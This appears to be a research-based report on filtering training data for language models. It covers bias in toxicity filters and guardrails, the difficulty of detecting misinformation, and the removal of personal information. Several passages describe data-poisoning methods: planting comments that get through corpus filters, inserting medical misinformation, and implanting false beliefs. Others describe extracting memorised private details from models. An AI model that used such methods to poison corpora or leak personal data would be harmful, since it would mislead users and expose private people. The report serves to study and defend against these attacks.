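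Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl. They identified the people named in these pages and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They used "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then applied seven filters and counted how many mentions of each group disappeared.

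| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (a classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia as model | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
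| Quality filter, OpenWebText as model | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The classifiers removed much less than Shutterstock's list, but they differed in what they removed. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. The other two also flagged most of Perspective's sentences (90% and 77%), but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did. Together, these two flagged about 3,900 sentences, of which roughly a quarter were flagged by both. A developer who picks one of these classifiers is also choosing a definition of harm, probably without knowing it.

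Both lists removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men of the same origin. The classifiers did too, except that Perspective treated post-colonial men and women alike. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at about four times the rate for Western men. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the lists and classifiers removed, though it was not among the five most common in the full sample. Some of the gap therefore comes from sexual pages that many developers would want to remove. Nobody labelled the sentences by hand, so the study cannot show how much of the gap comes from mistakes.

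The two quality filters removed mentions of men more often. Both compare a page with examples of good text, one using Wikipedia and the other OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users recommended. Both were poor filters for harm, because they kept a larger share of toxic sentences than of sentences in general. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that a list or classifier had flagged as toxic. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% and 69.3%.

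The sample is itself biased, since it covers only people with a Wikidata entry, most of whom are Western men. It leaves out the unnamed people and groups that hate speech often targets.

### An audit of filters and guardrails

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues extended this work to guardrail models and to words for groups, such as "transgender" or "Guatemalan". They compared Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard with four corpus filters: the two word lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a language model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities.

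Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, at 0.604. Llama Guard agreed less with MD-Judge (0.340) and Qwen3Guard (0.301), perhaps because its categories come from a company policy. Surprisingly, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, which have billions of parameters, reached many of the same verdicts as Shutterstock's 403-word list (kappas of 0.498 and 0.504), possibly because the models and the list both react to sexual text. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

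The researchers then calculated how often each system flagged sentences about different groups. The table omits HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% of the sentences about each of these groups.

| Group mentioned | HateBase | Shutterstock | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cisgender people | 5.7% | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 3.5% | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
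| Men | 6.0% | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 6.0% | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Central Americans | 0.2% | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| Western Europeans | 15.1% | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |

The researchers calculated these rates only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Shutterstock's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people in that set, not 76.8% of all sentences about transgender people.

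This selection can also create differences between groups. Suppose sentences about one group entered the sample mostly because of sexual words, and sentences about another mostly because of insults. A guardrail that flags sexual text more readily than insults will then flag sentences about the first group more often in this sample, even if it treats the two groups alike across the whole web. The near-total flagging rates for Central Americans may come from a batch of similar sexual pages, since Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences.

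The finding about women is better supported, because Stranisci and Hardmeier found a difference in the same direction when they counted all mentions. For transgender people and Central Americans, the audit's results come only from the selected sample. In that sample, the HateBase list and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people, so the pattern does not hold for every system.

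### What human readers would keep

The audit also compared the automated decisions with those of two linguistics students, who read 500 sentences. The students decided whether to remove each sentence and could describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged.

Some automated judgments are plainly mistaken, as when Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which one student wanted to keep as health information. In other cases, the decision to remove text depends on values. No filter flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of letting in masses of foreigners to win votes, but all three guardrails labeled it unsafe. The students argued for keeping it because removing it would lose a political viewpoint, while other readers might see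 it as a version of the Great Replacement theory. The students also argued for removing some advertisements for sex work as degrading, and for keeping others because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

The 88.5% is weak evidence of how often filters err in general. The researchers chose the sentences to over-represent cases where the systems disagreed, which are probably harder than a typical flagged sentence. The students saw each sentence without the rest of the page. They also weighed the downsides of keeping and removing each one, so keeping a sentence does not mean they considered it harmless.

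Two students cannot represent the many groups that the sentences mention. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but most answers were "keep". If each of them kept five sentences in six, they would agree on about 72% by chance, and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.46.

Their verdicts do undermine another of the audit's conclusions. The guardrails flagged thousands of sentences that all four filters had passed, and Stranisci and colleagues take this as evidence that the filters miss much harm. But many of these flags were for privacy or copyright, which the filters were never meant to detect. And if people would keep nine-tenths of what guardrails flag, a flag is poor evidence that a filter missed something harmful.

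### How bias enters through labels

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones, including the prejudices of the annotators who labelled them. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues studied widely used sets of labelled tweets and found that annotators rated tweets with features of African American English as toxic more often. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to call such tweets offensive. Annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

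Later tests by Deas and colleagues suggest that the problem persists. Of 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, 13 were more likely to remove web text in African American English than text in the English typical of white Americans. However, the researchers picked these texts with the same dialect model that had mislabelled many pages in C4, which weakens the result.

The Allen Institute checked its own classifier for dialect bias by running it on Reddit forums about countries and other places. The share of comments it labeled toxic differed by less than five percentage points between any two locations, and *Dolma* concludes that there is little or no bias. But comparing places would not reveal a bias against Black Americans, whose comments would be mixed with everyone else's in forums about American locations.

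Making language models larger does not remove dialect bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which harmful-content detectors flagged African American English disproportionately even when the text never mentioned race. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six language models would continue a text in its original dialect. All six favored standard English, and grammar was the strongest trigger. A model that treats a dialect as an error to correct may also misjudge its tone, though the study did not test hate speech detection.

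### Tests on ordinary posts, implicit hate and other languages

Most published accuracy figures come from datasets in which hate speech is much more common than in real life. For a more realistic test, *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. Three people labelled each tweet, and about 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

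The researchers measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all thresholds. It averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test particular skills, and 40% on academic datasets, but only 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of this fall occurs because the score drops as hateful posts become rarer. Random guessing would have scored about 0.7%, so the classifiers did better than chance, but a filter built on them would make many mistakes.

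Many of the false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful. On average, these made up nearly a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Some of the other false alarms quoted hate speech to question it. Others were replies that may or may not have been hateful, depending on an earlier tweet that the classifier could not see.

The definition of hate speech also contributed to the errors. The annotators counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, and these made up 66% of the hateful German tweets. Academic datasets concentrate on other targets, so classifiers trained on them had few such attacks to learn from.

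The best classifier for each language had an average precision of 23.1% across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Perspective usually beat the language models in the test, which were small models from 2024 with eight billion parameters. Today's leading models are far more capable and would probably do better, but developers cannot easily afford to run them on an entire corpus.

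Implicit hate, which insults a group through irony, metaphor or coded terms, remains harder to detect than open abuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which standard classifiers did worse on implicit hate, and GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, often misread hateful metaphors.

In languages with few labelled examples, finding a hate speech detector's errors takes specially designed tests. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) provides them for several Southeast Asian languages. The tests check whether a detector correctly classifies sentences with negation, harmless mentions of a group and replies that oppose hate speech. Failures on any of these may not show up in a single accuracy figure.

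### The case for classifiers

Defenders of classifiers can reply that many of these failures come from how developers use the tools. Dolma's pipeline and the June 2026 audit judged single sentences, although the surrounding page was available. One of the studies in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* found that just specifying which group a text targets improved language models' performance by roughly 20–30%. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) proposes having a language model write background information about a post, such as the meaning of a coded phrase, for a classifier to use.

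This works when the missing information is general knowledge or appears elsewhere on the page. It can't recover a deleted thread or identify an anonymous writer. It is also slow. At the speeds Pleias reports, labelling a billion passages would take one processor about 34,000 hours with Llama and about 830 hours with Celadon. Pleias's compromise is to run Celadon on everything and Llama only on the passages Celadon flags.

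Developers can also correct a classifier's errors. If it wrongly flags medical text, they can add harmless medical examples to its training set and test it again. With a word list, they can only keep or delete each word. But someone has to recognise the classifier's errors first, and for a dialect or a language with few speakers, that usually means hiring people who speak it.

Native speakers of a dialect may still disagree about how to judge texts. The three native speakers of African American English who worked with Deas and colleagues largely agreed on whether a text contained features of the dialect (kappa 0.747). They agreed much less on whether a text was appropriate for a language model to produce (0.188), and no more than chance would predict on whether it reinforced stereotypes (−0.021). A classifier trained on their answers about stereotypes would have had no consistent judgment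 to learn.

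## Why misinformation is hard to detect in text

The sentences "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin" have the same grammar and tone. Only someone who knows the capital can tell which one is false. A misinformation filter therefore needs facts from outside the text, and it needs them for every subject people write about.

### Hard cases for the definition

The sentence about Berlin clearly fits the definition of misinformation, but many texts are harder to classify.

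Some claims are true when written but become false later. A corpus with pages from many years includes some that name a prime minister who has since left office. Deleting those pages would remove an accurate record of the past, but a model trained on undated copies may give the old name as the current one. A filter should judge such claims as of the page's date, which it can do only if text extraction kept that date.

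Readers who know a satirical site understand that its articles are deliberately false, but software may not. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) notes that Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks, apparently because the model took Reddit jokes and articles from the satirical site The Onion at face value. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) uses satirical articles to test whether models repeat such stories as fact. One sample answer describes a secret agreement for Italy to send elite police to France after an election, and attributes the story to Le Monde.

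A fact-checking article repeats the false claim it refutes. A filter that judges each sentence separately could delete the claim and leave the refutation without the statement it refers to, while a filter that judges whole pages could delete both.

A text can also mislead by including some true facts and omitting others. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studies a rumour from Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, including charges against 24 for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Facebook posts falsely claimed that 183 arsonists had been arrested. An article about arson that mentioned only the 183 people facing legal action would give readers much the same impression without containing a false sentence. A checker would have to know what the article left out to detect the problem.

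Finally, experts may disagree, and even when they agree, they may be wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was responsible, and later research proved them largely right. A filter that followed the medical consensus of the time would have deleted their claim.

### Whether false text sounds different

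Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* that misinformation leaves traces in language. They list six patterns, including invented citations, emotional exaggeration, vague attributions such as "some experts believe", and questions that assume a falsehood, such as "When did the government admit the cover-up?" If these patterns were reliable, an ordinary classifier could learn them.

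However, honest writers use some of the same patterns. "Some experts believe" is a normal way to describe an open question, and "most scientists say X, while others argue Y" may accurately describe a dispute. A classifier that learned these patterns would penalise careful hedging and miss lies stated confidently in a dry tone.

In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how writing style affects whether misinformation misleads language models. They altered facts from Wikidata and had a language model write passages of about 500 words supporting the false versions, each in six styles, including an encyclopedia entry, a news report and a blog. Formal and objective language misled models more about simple facts, while subjective storytelling misled them more about claims that combined several facts, so no single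 style marked a passage as false.

Peng and colleagues also asked twelve models whether each passage was misinformation. GPT-4o flagged 91.4% of the passages with a simple factual error when it knew the correct fact, and 88.2% when it did not. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, flagged 19.2% when it knew the fact and 16.9% when it did not. They conclude that models can notice inconsistencies in a text even without knowing the subject.

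These percentages measure only recall, so a model may score high just by labelling many claims false. This could explain why a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 73.5% when it knew the fact and one with 72 billion scored 57.2%. The best models also caught about 99% of the simple "outdated" claims, but the researchers had given these claims future dates, which a model can flag without knowing any facts and which wouldn't appear on a page that names a former prime minister.

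### Checking claims one by one

Claim-level checking follows the steps a human fact-checker would take. Software splits a page into separate claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "It has moved to the primary school" becomes "The polling station for this district has moved to the primary school." The software then searches a reference collection for evidence, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide.

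A search for evidence about a claim often finds nothing decisive. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, searched Common Crawl for keywords from exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. About 7–22% of the pages did either, depending on the subject. The rest mentioned the topic without settling the question, or were irrelevant. Evidence is probably scarcer for claims about a local polling station or a hostel than for these exam questions, which have textbook answers.

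Evidence helps models detect misinformation when the search finds it. Peng and colleagues gave models a text, reconstructed from external sources, about the claim's main subject. Detection improved by 6.0% for one model and 20.6% for another.

Changes of meaning are still hard to detect, even in medicine, which has good reference works. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, models distinguished genuine clinical guidelines from altered ones with 44.0% to 78.2% accuracy. GPT-4.1 caught 98% of outdated versions and 92.5% of fabricated citations but had no advantage on changes of meaning. When the researchers removed a warning, changed a dose or made a similar change, models chose the dangerous version in 56% of 5,332 trials. DeepSeek Reasoner, the most accurate model overall, was right less than half the time on missing warnings and wrong doses. Today's leading models would probably do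 better, but they are expensive to run on billions of pages.

Checking works better when someone has already organised the facts. A team led by Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, built a screen for medical answers and published it in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. The screen compares the relationships in a model's answer with those in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. NYU Langone reports that the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content in a simulation.

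*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, gives the screen's precision as 81.3% and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as 85.7%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because an F1 of 85.7% and a recall of 91.9% imply a precision of about 80%. Either way, roughly one flag in five was wrong. The screen checks a model's answers, not its training corpus. Few subjects have databases as thorough as those in medicine. The screen might also flag a true discovery that nobody has added to the graph yet.

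### What checking a whole corpus would cost

The *Olmo 3* web pipeline started with 252.6 billion documents and had 38.7 billion left after applying fixed rules and a language test. If each remaining document contained ten checkable claims and a checker read 1,500 tokens of evidence per claim, it would have to check 387 billion claims and read about 580 trillion tokens, nearly six times the English web text that Reflection had before removing near-duplicates. The reading would cost $58 million at an assumed ten cents per million tokens, and one search per claim, at a tenth of a cent each, would add $387 million.

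Developers could spend less by checking each repeated claim once, or by checking only subjects where errors are dangerous. The checker's mistakes would be harder to reduce. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and the filter drops a page after a single rejection. If the errors are independent, the filter would delete about 40% of entirely accurate pages with ten claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Even with a 1% error rate, it would delete almost 10% of them. Long pages would be the most likely to be deleted, as they were under C4's word list.

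Removing only the rejected claims would avoid this. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a pipeline that deletes incorrect claims from documents and merges the rest into new text. The researchers used it to prepare data for fine-tuning, a shorter training stage after pretraining. Applying this method to a web corpus would mean rewriting billions of pages and might add new errors.

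### Rating websites instead

Source-level filtering applies one reliability rating to a whole site. A developer looks up each page's address in a list of ratings, then removes pages from unreliable sites or includes fewer of them. The lookup takes almost no computation, so most of the work is in rating the sites.

The raters are often small groups. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combines two open lists of unreliable sites with data from Google's fact-checking and security services. Melissa Zimdars and the OpenSources project made one list, and a team at the Reynolds Journalism Institute maintains the other. Loth and colleagues advise treating the resulting ratings as "one signal among many". A developer who uses them as the only test adopts the judgments of a few academics and journalists, much as C4's makers adopted those of Shutterstock's engineers.

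Ratings can also reflect the outlook of one country or profession. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models judge news outlets, compares the models' judgments with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The paper describes these ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It treats them as one professional standard rather than the truth about any outlet.

Even a fair reliability rating describes only a site's average, so filtering by rating can keep a reliable newspaper's mistakes and remove accurate football results from an unreliable site. A single score is of little use for Facebook or Reddit, where millions of people write, and a new site has no rating. Readers' comments can also put false claims on a highly rated newspaper's pages.

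### How planted text gets through

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily planted comments could enter a training corpus. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers inserted their text into saved copies of web pages, then ran the copies through the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3.

| Step | Share that passes |
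|---|---:|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps | 0.13% |

Each percentage applies to what passed the previous step, so their product estimates the chance that an attempt on a random crawled page ends up in the corpus. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But reaching that amount would require posting on every crawled page with a comment section. The estimate may also be too high, because sites can have defences against automated posting that aren't visible in saved copies.

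None of these filters tests whether a comment is true. The quality filter scores the whole page, so a false comment can enter the corpus alongside a good article. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The researchers do not consider this difference significant.

Three proposed methods are filtering comments separately from articles, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find late additions. All three use information about where text came from, so nobody has to decide whether it is true. They would also remove some useful discussion.

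Ordinary errors are a separate problem, and they seem to be rare on textbook facts. In the searches by Mohri and colleagues, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least twelve to one in astronomy, biology and medical genetics, and there were no contradicting pages for world religions. The ratio could be very different for rumours about an election or a disaster.

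### What false text does to a model

Large models seem to tolerate a lot of low-quality text, but Mohri and colleagues expect falsehoods to be different. They argue that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital.

Even a small amount of misinformation in training data can make a model's answers more harmful. Oermann's team simulated an attack on the Pile, a public training corpus, by replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation. According to the clinical review, this increased harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%. The models' scores on standard tests did not change, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the increase.

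Graf and colleagues planted text in the training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found a clear effect that later training mostly removed. Their largest model preferred the favoured company in 52.5% of comparisons without the planted text, and in 63.7% when it made up 0.001% of the training tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the figure fell to 53.6%, against 51.3% for a model that had never seen the planted text. Such a small difference could be chance, since the test used only three pairs of companies. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, and preferring Boeing is closer to an opinion than a factual error, so these results may not apply to medical falsehoods in larger models.

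Much larger amounts of false text can make false beliefs hard to remove. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 artificial documents for each false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained models usually applied such claims to related tasks and defended them when another model argued against them for four turns. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were less stable. Plausible errors therefore seem more dangerous than absurd ones, at least in these amounts.

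Tian and Rizoiu studied whether a wrong answer leads to a wrong decision. They trained eight models on false statements about capitals, 1,000 for each country, and trained matching models on true ones. They used the models in a game with eight city cards. Each model answered seven questions, such as whether France's capital is one of four named cities, and a program with a fixed rule picked the city that best fit the answers. The table gives results for four of the models.

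| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Game picks false capital (true / false training) | Game picks correct capital (true / false training) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% / 4.9% | 91.4% / 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |

Across all eight models, the false capital won 95.8–100% of direct comparisons, but the game picked it only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. The increase was small partly because the game's rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven. Accuracy fell by 3.3–26.4 points, which in most models is more than the extra picks of the false capital explain. The rule can pick a third city when some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one.

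A model could also answer a question correctly and still make the wrong decision. In a test of the smallest model with half as many false statements, 63 picks switched from the true capital to the false one. In 26 of these, the model still answered correctly when asked for the capital directly.

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair a model by training it on the correct facts. It preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but accuracy in the game was only 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. A model with no false training that received the same corrections scored 88.4%. These results come from three runs of one model, with false statements replacing the true ones in the training text. In another version, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, and accuracy after correction was 82.7%. A web corpus usually contains both true and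 false versions of a claim, so this second result may be closer to what happens in normal pretraining.

The bushfire posts had a different effect. After a model was trained on them, 15 of its 36 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 were answers to prompts that didn't mention arson. Only seven included the figure of 183.

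The researchers rewrote the posts to find out which part led the model to learn the false story. Posts with the correct number, 24, and the words "arrests for arson" led to false claims about arrests in 58.3% of answers, while posts with the wrong number and an accurate description of the charges led to no such claims. A claim-level checker that compared only the numbers would have passed the more damaging posts.

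### Keeping falsehoods and labelling them

Raza and colleagues propose using falsehoods in training instead of trying to remove them all. They argue that a model that has never been trained on a false claim has not learned to reject it. Their method, which they call immunization, adds a small share of known falsehoods to the fine-tuning data, each labeled as false and paired with a correction. The falsehoods must cover many subjects. Developers must also keep them apart from ordinary training data, because without the labels the same text would teach the model misinformation.

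The researchers collected 1,611 false claims from fact-checkers and mixed them with 30,609 truthful questions and answers, so that the falsehoods made up 5% of the examples. After training on this mixture, four models rejected an average of 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. Their average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and their general knowledge scores barely changed.

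The protection carried over only partly to new subjects. A model trained on health misinformation alone rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. Training on a larger share of falsehoods brought further but smaller gains. For one model, going from 5% to 20% raised its rejection rate from 79.0% to 85.0% but lowered its general knowledge score from 57.9% to 55.2%.

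The rejection test contains only false claims, so a model that became more likely to reject any claim, true or false, would also improve. Raza and colleagues name excessive refusal as an open problem. However, they are right that a model can learn a fact and still fail to defend it. In tests by Le Jeune and colleagues, 10 of 17 models were worse at refuting false claims when the user sounded confident, and 11 were less resistant to misinformation when told to be brief.

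A label that gives only the source takes less work to produce. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding each page's web address before its text during pretraining. This can help a model distinguish a meme about a chief executive from a biography. But the method also worked with scrambled addresses, which suggests that it mainly helps the model group texts from the same site. The model would still have to learn which groups are unreliable.

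The SMeL Test shows that models can be bad at detecting misinformation in documents they read to answer a question. Ahdritz and Kleiman invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, then had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. Each document came with a web address or a note that its source was unknown. In the hardest task, a model received one unreliable document, 15 irrelevant ones and instructions not to answer from untrustworthy sources. Every model repeated the unreliable claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always.

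The models could usually identify the better sources when asked, but they did not apply that distinction. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. Models that reason step by step before answering also did better, so today's newer, stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes.

The results are a warning about source labels but are less informative about immunization, because an address leaves the model to work out that a claim is doubtful, while Raza and colleagues' labels mark it as false and give the truth. More explicit labels can also help when a model reads documents to answer questions. *CrEst* (2025) cites research in which attaching human credibility ratings to documents significantly improved models' answers. To avoid needing human raters, *CrEst* proposes estimating a document's credibility from how closely it resembles others on the same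 subject. An organised campaign could defeat this by publishing many similar falsehoods.

Explicit labels require someone to check each claim first. Fact-checkers had already checked the 1,611 claims in the immunization experiment, but nobody has checked the hundreds of billions of claims in a web corpus. Labelling is therefore more practical for well-known falsehoods used in fine-tuning than for all the text used in pretraining.

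### Who decides what is true

A developer who filters training text for truth decides for all the model's users which claims it can learn from. Tools that remove text promoting fake cancer cures could also remove criticism of a government or an unpopular scientific theory. Users would find this hard to notice because they cannot see what is missing from the corpus.

Raza and colleagues would limit the false label to claims that experts have clearly discredited, such as dangerous health myths and proven hoaxes, and would require additional human oversight for contested claims. This would keep many political and scientific disputes from being labeled false, but someone still has to decide when a consensus is strong enough. For example, most doctors in the early 1980s might have classed the bacterial theory of ulcers as discredited, though it was later accepted.

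Openness would make such mistakes easier to find. Anyone can inspect the ratings in CRED-1 and object to them. Raza and colleagues also want records that trace every labelled falsehood from its source to the finished model, and a way for the public to report errors. Commercial developers publish far less about their filters than this would require.

Defenders of filtering can also reply that an unfiltered corpus is not neutral, since it gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most text. Graf and colleagues warn that propagandists could more easily dominate the online text in a language that has little of it than in English. This risk is a good reason to limit mass posting, but it doesn't show that any particular company should settle political disputes.

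The objection is weaker where a recognised authority can settle the question. An election office decides where people vote, and a medicine's official leaflet gives its dose. No comparable authority can settle how reliable a newspaper is or what caused a war. Developers could keep different organisations' ratings separate instead of reducing them to one score, so that disagreements remain visible. They could also ask users which sources they trust, but a user vote cannot establish facts such as the location of a polling station.

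## Finding and removing personal information

Unlike misinformation, a private telephone number in training text is usually correct, and it does harm when a model repeats it to a stranger. Developers therefore try to find personal details and delete or replace them before training. Their tools find some kinds of detail much better than others.

### Why models repeat private details

A model can predict a passage well by storing it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes this memorisation from extraction, which happens when the model outputs the stored text. Extraction experiments can find only part of what a model has memorised.

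In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of training text from OpenAI's GPT-2 just by querying it. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and each came from a single training document. Of 604 passages, 46 named people outside news reports and 32 gave contact details, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023).

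Training text is easier to extract from larger models and when it is repeated more often in the corpus, according to research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). This is one reason developers remove duplicates. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

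Corpus size also affects how easily personal information can be recovered from a model. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the corpus contained planted texts, such as biographies. A password that appeared once in the corpus was easier to recover when the corpus was small. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text with more data and placing it early in training. However, adding more web pages also brings in more people's personal information.

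Much longer extractions are now possible. Cooper describes an experiment that recovered an entire Harry Potter novel, almost word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Such experiments show what a determined person can get out of a model, but are weak evidence of what it reveals in ordinary use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the two in three open models with public training data. When the prompts were the openings of training documents, 0.14–0.52% of outputs were exact copies of at least 50 tokens. When they were ordinary sentences, the figure was at most 0.03%. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as with document openings, but most of it was software licences, code and templates.

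### Memorised or guessed

To prove that a model has memorised a passage, researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can occur by chance. Phone numbers and email addresses are far too short for this test.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from the Pile. They prompted models trained on that corpus with up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model got nearly 20% of the email addresses right but less than 5% of the phone numbers.

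Some of these successes may be guesses. A model that reads "Anna Berg" and the name of her employer can often work out her work address without having memorised it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 32 languages by measuring how much of each answer the prompt revealed. The largest model tested completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts that revealed little of the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero.

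Guessing cannot explain every leak. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with a blank email header, which contains no clues to any address. The replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. That collection holds about half a million messages from one company's staff, so many of its addresses probably appear many times. The addresses Luo and colleagues tested may have been much rarer.

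A person may not care whether a model memorised her address or guessed it, but the difference matters to developers because deleting the address from the training text does not stop a model from guessing it.

### Four kinds of detector

Regular expressions are text patterns that can find personal details by their format. A pattern for email addresses matches some characters, an @ sign and a domain such as example.org. Phone numbers are harder to detect because many other numbers have the same format. For example, 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, looks like a Dallas phone number. Subramani and colleagues added rules to exclude product codes and placeholders such as 123-456-7890. Even so, their estimates for the Pile imply that only 22% of the ordinary US phone numbers they detected were real, compared with 77% of the email addresses.

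Name recognition uses a model that has learned to label words as people, places or organisations from their context, so it can find names that aren't on any list. Microsoft's free tool Presidio combines name recognition with text patterns.

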